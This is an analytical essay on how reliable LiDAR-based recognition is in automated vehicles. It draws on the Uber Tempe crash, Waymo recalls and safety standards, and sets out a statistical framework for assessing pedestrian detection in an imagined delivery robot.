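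The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how an object's label determined its predicted path. The software assigned each vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Each time it relabelled a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no record of movement. When it kept a label long enough to build a new history, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane, like a vehicle or bicycle.

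The label was thus both wrong and unstable. The classifier benchmarks described earlier do not measure instability, because they score each object separately instead of following it over time. Suppose a classifier labels a pedestrian correctly in 90% of scans, with errors at random, and the sensor makes ten scans a second. The classifier would make an error once a second on average, and with Uber's design, the software would have lost the pedestrian's history each time.

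Even a correct label might not have prevented the crash, because the software had a separate fault in prediction. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their measured velocity, but only while it continued to label them as pedestrians. Uber later added crossing as a possible goal for these pedestrians and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

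The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

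The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have only reduced the impact speed to 30–35 mph, because the deceleration would still have been building up. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of this build-up to 20 m/s³. At that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

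Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

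Supervision also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months earlier. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It treated the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path as a known kind of limitation that Uber should have managed.

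Even this detailed investigation does not explain why the software mislabelled the pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalking. In another, it says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. It does not establish whether the errors came from the bicycle beside her, the small number of LiDAR points or something else. Uber reported that a later version of its software, tested in simulation, labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the technical changes the NTSB lists concern tracking, prediction and braking, so they do not explain the correct label.

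### Waymo's pole, gates and chains

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, operates robotaxis without anyone behind the wheel. On 21 May 2024, one of its empty cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. A copy of the federal crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794*, gives its speed as 8 mph. Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

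- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for a drifting plastic bag. If this reading is right, the sensors registered the pole, but the software misjudged how dangerous it was. The filing does not disclose whether the software recognised the object as a pole or which sensors contributed to the score. It lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

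The other three conditions concern the map, the route and the surroundings. The car usually had another reason to keep away from poles, so the software could have given many of them low scores without causing a collision. Waymo updated both the software and the map, so the repair does not show whether a better score alone would have been enough. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how the low score went undetected in peer review, simulation and road testing. NHTSA (2024) omits the score from its public summary of the recall and mentions only a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object.

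A week before the pole collision, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, described in *Investigation PE24016* (2024). It initially covered 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and none caused injuries. Some of the cars hit gates or chains across their path. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles over these collisions. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to seven collisions that NHTSA cited and nine more that Waymo reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024.

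According to the filing, the collisions resulted from how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. The filing does not separate the two or give a number for each, and the cause is again "NR". Chains could plausibly be hard to detect because they are thin. LiDAR beams in rows 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so a chain could hang between two rows without returning any points. But a car could also detect a chain and wrongly treat it as harmless, as may have happened with the pole, and that fault would need a different repair.

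Waymo had finished installing the new software more than four months before it filed the recall. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA ended its investigation in July 2025, citing the two recalls. By then, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes. The number of known failures therefore depends partly on whether a regulator looks for them.

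Waymo cars have since hit other thin objects, including a fallen utility line in Phoenix in August 2025 (NHTSA crash report, *Report 30270-11546*) and another in Atlanta in April 2026 (NHTSA crash report, *Report 30270-14943*). These collisions do not prove that the 2024 update failed, because a hanging line differs from a gate.

### Recalls and investigations since late 2025

Most of the later recalls concern how Waymo's cars responded to what they had detected. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA noted that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy. These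 measures can reduce the number of incidents without improving recognition.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after robotaxis entered closed construction zones on freeways. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Recognition faults may therefore have contributed, but as with the gates and chains, the wording doesn't establish how many incidents involved one. To recognise a closed lane, the software has to detect the cones and infer from their arrangement which side is closed.

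A fault may persist after a recall repair. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine Waymo's school-bus remedy because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The same month, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The manual traffic control recall followed a collision in which something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer directing it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

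An open investigation could provide better evidence about recognition. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) notes that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB is also investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause. A timeline like the one for Tempe would show when the sensors first registered the child and whether the software could have reacted sooner.

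### What the records leave out

These cases are too few to estimate how often recognition fails, and they come from only two companies. They also enter the record because of a collision or a traffic violation, so harmless labeling errors are unlikely to appear. All of them involve cars, so they would be a poor guide to failures in mobile robots, which move more slowly and often work indoors.

Waymo's filings describe faults in a "perception system" or a whole driving system, so readers cannot attribute them to a point cloud model. The Tempe timeline comes closer because it identifies the LiDAR labels, but it does not include their confidence scores or what led the software to assign them. A method such as OccAM's Laser could test which points supported the label "bicycle", but outside researchers would need the recorded scans and the company's proprietary model to use it.

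### Why a low crash rate is not enough

A vehicle's crash rate depends on everything that happens between a recognition error and a collision. The figures below are hypothetical. Each row after the first counts only the cases left from the row above.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR model misses a pedestrian | 1 in 100 encounters | 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Other sensors miss the pedestrian too | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
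| Neither car nor pedestrian avoids the collision | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Collisions | 1 in 200,000 encounters | 1 in 200,000 encounters |

The first vehicle's LiDAR model misses pedestrians ten times as often as the second's, but both vehicles have the same crash rate. If mud covered the cameras, the first would become far more dangerous than the second. Uber's test vehicles also had human operators as a safeguard. The vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Those trips were not evidence that the software could recognise such pedestrians and predict their paths, because an operator could intervene whenever it failed.

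Many crashes are also unrelated to recognition. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car, so a crash rate based on these events would mostly measure how other people drive.

Rates per mile can also hide frequent failures on rare objects. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*. If it had driven 50 million miles by the end of 2024, the 16 known collisions with gates and chains would amount to about one every 3 million miles. But if the cars had encountered only 1,600 closed gates and chains in that time, they would have hit one in every hundred. The filing does not give the number of encounters, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per encounter.

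Finally, the cars drove those miles on many versions of the software. The recall over gates and chains covers releases from March 2022 to November 2024, and an update can change the recognition model without changing the name of the driving system. A low crash rate over several years may therefore reflect models that the cars no longer use.

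## What an adequate assessment would require

A developer has to justify a recognition model before it has any record on the road. Several safety standards and regulations describe how to do this. They require a reasoned case supported by evidence, but leave the developer to choose most of the tests and thresholds.

### Standards and regulations

Older vehicle safety standards cover malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A recognition model can also cause harm while every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system brakes because its recognition is not accurate enough for the situation and it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. ISO lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input as another possible cause, and considers these problems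 particularly relevant to machine learning.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI components. It calls for an assurance argument, which links the claim that a component is safe to the evidence for it. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The specification also does not give details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

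UL, a US standards organisation, takes a similar approach in UL 4600, its standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Developers must address a list of topics, including misleading sensor data and biased training data. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance. A March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the draft rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring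 than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | published in 2022, due for revision | series-production road vehicles, except mopeds |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in 2024, due for revision | series-production road vehicles, except mopeds |
| UL 4600 | third edition, published in 2023 | vehicles that can operate without human supervision |
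| UN rules | adopted, expected in force in January 2027 | passenger and goods vehicles |

*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* in The Korea Herald attributes the January date to a UN official. WAM instead reported that the rules would take effect about a month after the vote. The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, which may explain the difference.

The EU's AI Act (2024), which takes effect in stages, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of its duties do not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval.

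The published scopes and summaries of the ISO, UL and UN documents mention no test or threshold specific to point cloud models, and the AI Act contains none. A developer could therefore follow all of them and still have to decide how many pedestrians a LiDAR model may miss.

### An imagined delivery robot

Suppose a company wants a delivery robot, which travels on pavements at up to 6 km/h, to recognise pedestrians with a LiDAR model. UL 4600 is the most relevant of these standards, although UL (2023) leaves requirements for specific functions such as delivery to other standards. The ISO documents cover road vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN expert groups consider delivery robots a possible case for a future vehicle category.

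The assessment starts with the operating conditions. The company might limit the robot to one city's pavements and crossings, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. Even if the company excluded snow, the assessment would still have to cover it. In UL's example, the developer must argue that the vehicle can stop safely in unexpected snow, and that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable.

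The robot's speed affects how far away it must recognise a person. If it is moving at 6 km/h, reacts after half a second and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it takes 1.6 seconds and 1.8 metres to stop. A child running towards it at 3 m/s covers 4.8 metres in that time, so the model has to recognise the child from about 7 metres away. If the LiDAR's beams are 2 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally, a child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide returns about 50 points at that distance. Results on objects with 1,024 points would be weak evidence that the model can recognise a child from so few.

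Some hazards depend on the sensor alone. If the sensor is mounted 60 centimetres above the ground and its lowest beam points 15 degrees downwards, no beam reaches the ground within 2.2 metres. A person lying next to the robot could return no points at all, and improving the model would not help.

### From harm to an acceptable error rate

The model's errors differ in how much harm they can do:

| Error | Possible result |
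|---|---|
| Misses a person or finds them too late | collision, most dangerous for small children and frail people |
| Labels a person as a post | the robot expects no movement and passes too close |
| Reports a person who is not there | the robot stops, possibly in the middle of a crossing |

A single accuracy score would count failing to detect a child and stopping unnecessarily as equal errors. The company needs a separate limit for each, which it can set by working backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. ISO calls such a limit an acceptance criterion, and gives the example of one accident per a certain number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics.

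Suppose the company accepts at most one collision with a pedestrian in 100,000 kilometres, and the robot has to avoid ten people per kilometre. That allows one collision per million encounters. If a contact sensor, a camera or the pedestrian prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise follow a miss, the model can miss at most one person in 10,000.

The assumption that the other safeguards prevent 99% of the collisions needs separate evidence, because camera and LiDAR detectors often miss the same objects. If those safeguards prevented only 90%, the model would have to miss no more than one person in 100,000.

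### Test data and separate scores

The test scans should come from the same LiDAR model the robot will use, mounted at the same height and running the same software. They should include children, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles and people partly hidden by parked cars. People and streets in the test data should not appear in the training data, because the model might otherwise do well by recognising the surroundings. The people who label the scans need another source, such as video, or they may overlook the same pedestrians as the model.

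Robustness, calibration and the handling of unknown objects need separate scores.

| Property | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | rain, dirt on the sensor, partly hidden people | share of people missed in each condition, at several severities |
| Attack | lasers and physical objects, used by testers who know the design | success rate of the most damaging attack and the equipment it needs |
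| Calibration | confidence of reported detections in each condition | calibration error, and how well confidence separates right from wrong |
| Unknown objects | kinds of object absent from the training data | how often the robot fails to avoid them |

A company that used only ISO 21448 might never test whether a laser can hide a pedestrian, because that standard excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), leaves out most details of information security but includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A certificate would count towards the attack score only for the changes it covers.

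An adequate assessment would need to test several levels of severity, because the ranking of models can change as conditions worsen. In Alonso and colleagues' tests, PointMLP had a lower calibration error than DGCNN under light noise (0.129 against 0.266) but a higher one under heavy noise (0.584 against 0.455). A company that tested only light noise would have chosen the model whose confidence was less reliable under heavy noise.

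A detector's calibration error covers only the objects it reports, because a pedestrian it misses has no box and therefore no confidence score. A detector could be perfectly calibrated on everything it reports and still miss one person in ten, so an adequate assessment needs both the calibration error and the share of people missed.

The robot does not need to label unknown objects correctly, because it can stop for any solid object in its path. Stopping is safer for a slow robot on a pavement than for a car on a motorway. The test should therefore include objects such as mobility scooters and fallen branches, and record whether the robot avoids them.

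### Repeated training

The company should train each model several times from different random starting points. In two of Chowdhury and colleagues' three rounds of training, PointNet++ had the highest accuracy on corrupted objects, but in the other, PointMLP and RIConv++ were statistically tied for the highest. If a company trained each model only once, the starting point might determine which model it chose.

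Chowdhury and colleagues also decided in advance how small a change was worth detecting. They used a pilot test with one object per class to work out how many objects they needed, and they left the pilot objects out of the main test. A company that decides these things after seeing the results can keep adjusting the test until the model passes.

Repeated runs measure how dependable the training process is, but the robot uses only one of the resulting models. If the company picks the best of five on a test set, part of that model's lead is probably luck, so the company needs fresh data to estimate the model's error rate. It also has to repeat at least part of the assessment whenever it retrains the model.

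### How many trials are enough

Suppose the chosen model recognises every pedestrian in n independent trials. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, classifying all 2,468 test objects in ModelNet40 correctly would only support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 in 820, and only for similar objects.

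Failures raise the number of trials required:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The company has to choose one row before it starts. If it plans 30,000 trials, sees a failure and then continues to 47,400, it gives itself a second chance to pass, and the 95% figure no longer holds.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model that misses one person in 100,000 is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. A longer test that allows a few failures would reject fewer good models.

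The bound applies to the overall mixture of people in the test. If 500 of the 30,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the model recognises all 500, the upper bound for wheelchair users is 3/500, or 1 in 167. Their failure rate could therefore be 60 times the limit even when the overall result meets it. Supporting a separate claim of 1 in 10,000 for wheelchair users would require 30,000 trials with them.

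The formula also does not apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for a case where the model fails instead of drawing one at random.

### Why frames are not separate trials

A LiDAR that makes ten scans a second records 30,000 scans in 50 minutes, but counting each scan as a separate trial would be a mistake. If a person in a long coat walks in front of a robot for ten seconds, the 100 scans show the same coat, the same street and nearly the same pose. A model that recognises the person in one scan will probably do so in the next, so the later scans add little information.

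Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

effective trials = n / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

where n is the number of scans, m is the number of scans per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. For 300 people with 100 scans each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 scans are worth about 594 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. This is only a rough guide, because the formula was designed for averages and not for tests without failures. The company also could not estimate the correlation from a test in which the model never failed.

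A safer choice is to count each encounter with a person as one trial, and the trial as a failure if the model does not recognise the person in time for the robot to stop. This also reflects the harm better, because tracking software can often compensate for one missed scan but not for ten in a row.

Even separate encounters may not be independent. The same rain and the same dirt on the sensor affect every encounter the robot has on one wet afternoon. At ten encounters per kilometre, 30,000 encounters take 3,000 kilometres, or 500 hours at full speed. Ten robots could cover that in little more than a week, but a test spread over many streets, seasons and individual sensors would be much stronger evidence.

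### When an explanation counts as evidence

An attribution map that highlights a pedestrian's legs looks reassuring, but the usual faithfulness measures cannot establish that the model relies on them. The company can check an explanation method more directly by planting faults in copies of the model. For example:

1. It adds a small cluster of points at knee height to most pedestrians in the training data, and to nothing else.
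2. It trains a copy on this data and confirms that the copy misses many people once the cluster is gone.
3. It trains other copies with different faults, such as reliance on a kerb next to the person, and some with no planted fault.
4. It gives all the copies to engineers who do not know which are faulty, and asks them to find the faults using the explanations.
5. A second group does the same with only the models' predictions and confidence scores.

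The explanations pass if the first group finds clearly more faults without flagging more of the sound copies as faulty. The sound copies matter because an engineer who suspects every model would find every fault. Step 2 matters because a model may ignore the planted cluster, and an explanation that leaves the cluster out would then be correct.

Planted faults are probably simpler than those that arise on their own, so a second test uses the real model to check whether an explanation helps an engineer predict new errors. Suppose the maps suggest that the model depends on seeing two separate legs. The engineer predicts in writing that it will miss people in long skirts more often than people in trousers at the same distance. The company then records 400 new people in each group. If the model misses 24 people in skirts and four in trousers, the explanation has led to a fault that the company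 can repair. If the numbers are about equal, the maps were misleading, even if they looked plausible.

The prediction has to come before the new recordings, because it is easy to find an explanation for errors that have already happened. The company should also check whether engineers who saw only a list of past errors would have made the same prediction.

### Whether testing is enough without explanations

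One view is that extensive testing can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism is poorly understood. A low failure rate protects pedestrians whatever the reason for it, and a convincing but wrong explanation could make engineers trust a bad model. UL 4600 is compatible with this view in one respect, since it does not require any particular technology.

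A common objection to relying on tests is that they cover only the conditions somebody anticipated. A company might test in rain and darkness but never think of a street festival where people wear large costumes. ISO 21448 has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios, so a list of passed tests does not complete the assessment.

This reply is too strong for tests that sample ordinary operation. If the robot records everyone it meets over several months, the data will include situations nobody planned for, about as often as they occur. Such tests are still weak on rare and future conditions. A situation that arises once in 100,000 encounters has a 26% chance of appearing in a test of 30,000. A new kind of scooter that goes on sale next year cannot appear in the test at all.

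An explanation could help with these cases if it revealed a dependence, such as the one on separate legs, that let an engineer foresee the trouble with costumes. The engineer would still have to think of the costume, and the explanation method would first have to pass tests like the two above. No published study described here has applied both tests to an explanation method for a LiDAR pedestrian detector.

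The case for using the delivery robot without explanations is fairly good, as long as claims about it are limited to the conditions tested. The robot is slow, it can stop for anything it does not recognise, and the company can restrict where it operates. Monitoring would then have to find the faults that testing missed. ISO 21448 includes activities during operation, and the UN rules require monitoring of the vehicles they cover, but monitoring finds some faults only after they have put someone at risk. The case for explanations is stronger where a single error can kill, as with a car at 60 km/h, because waiting for failures in service is much harder to defend.
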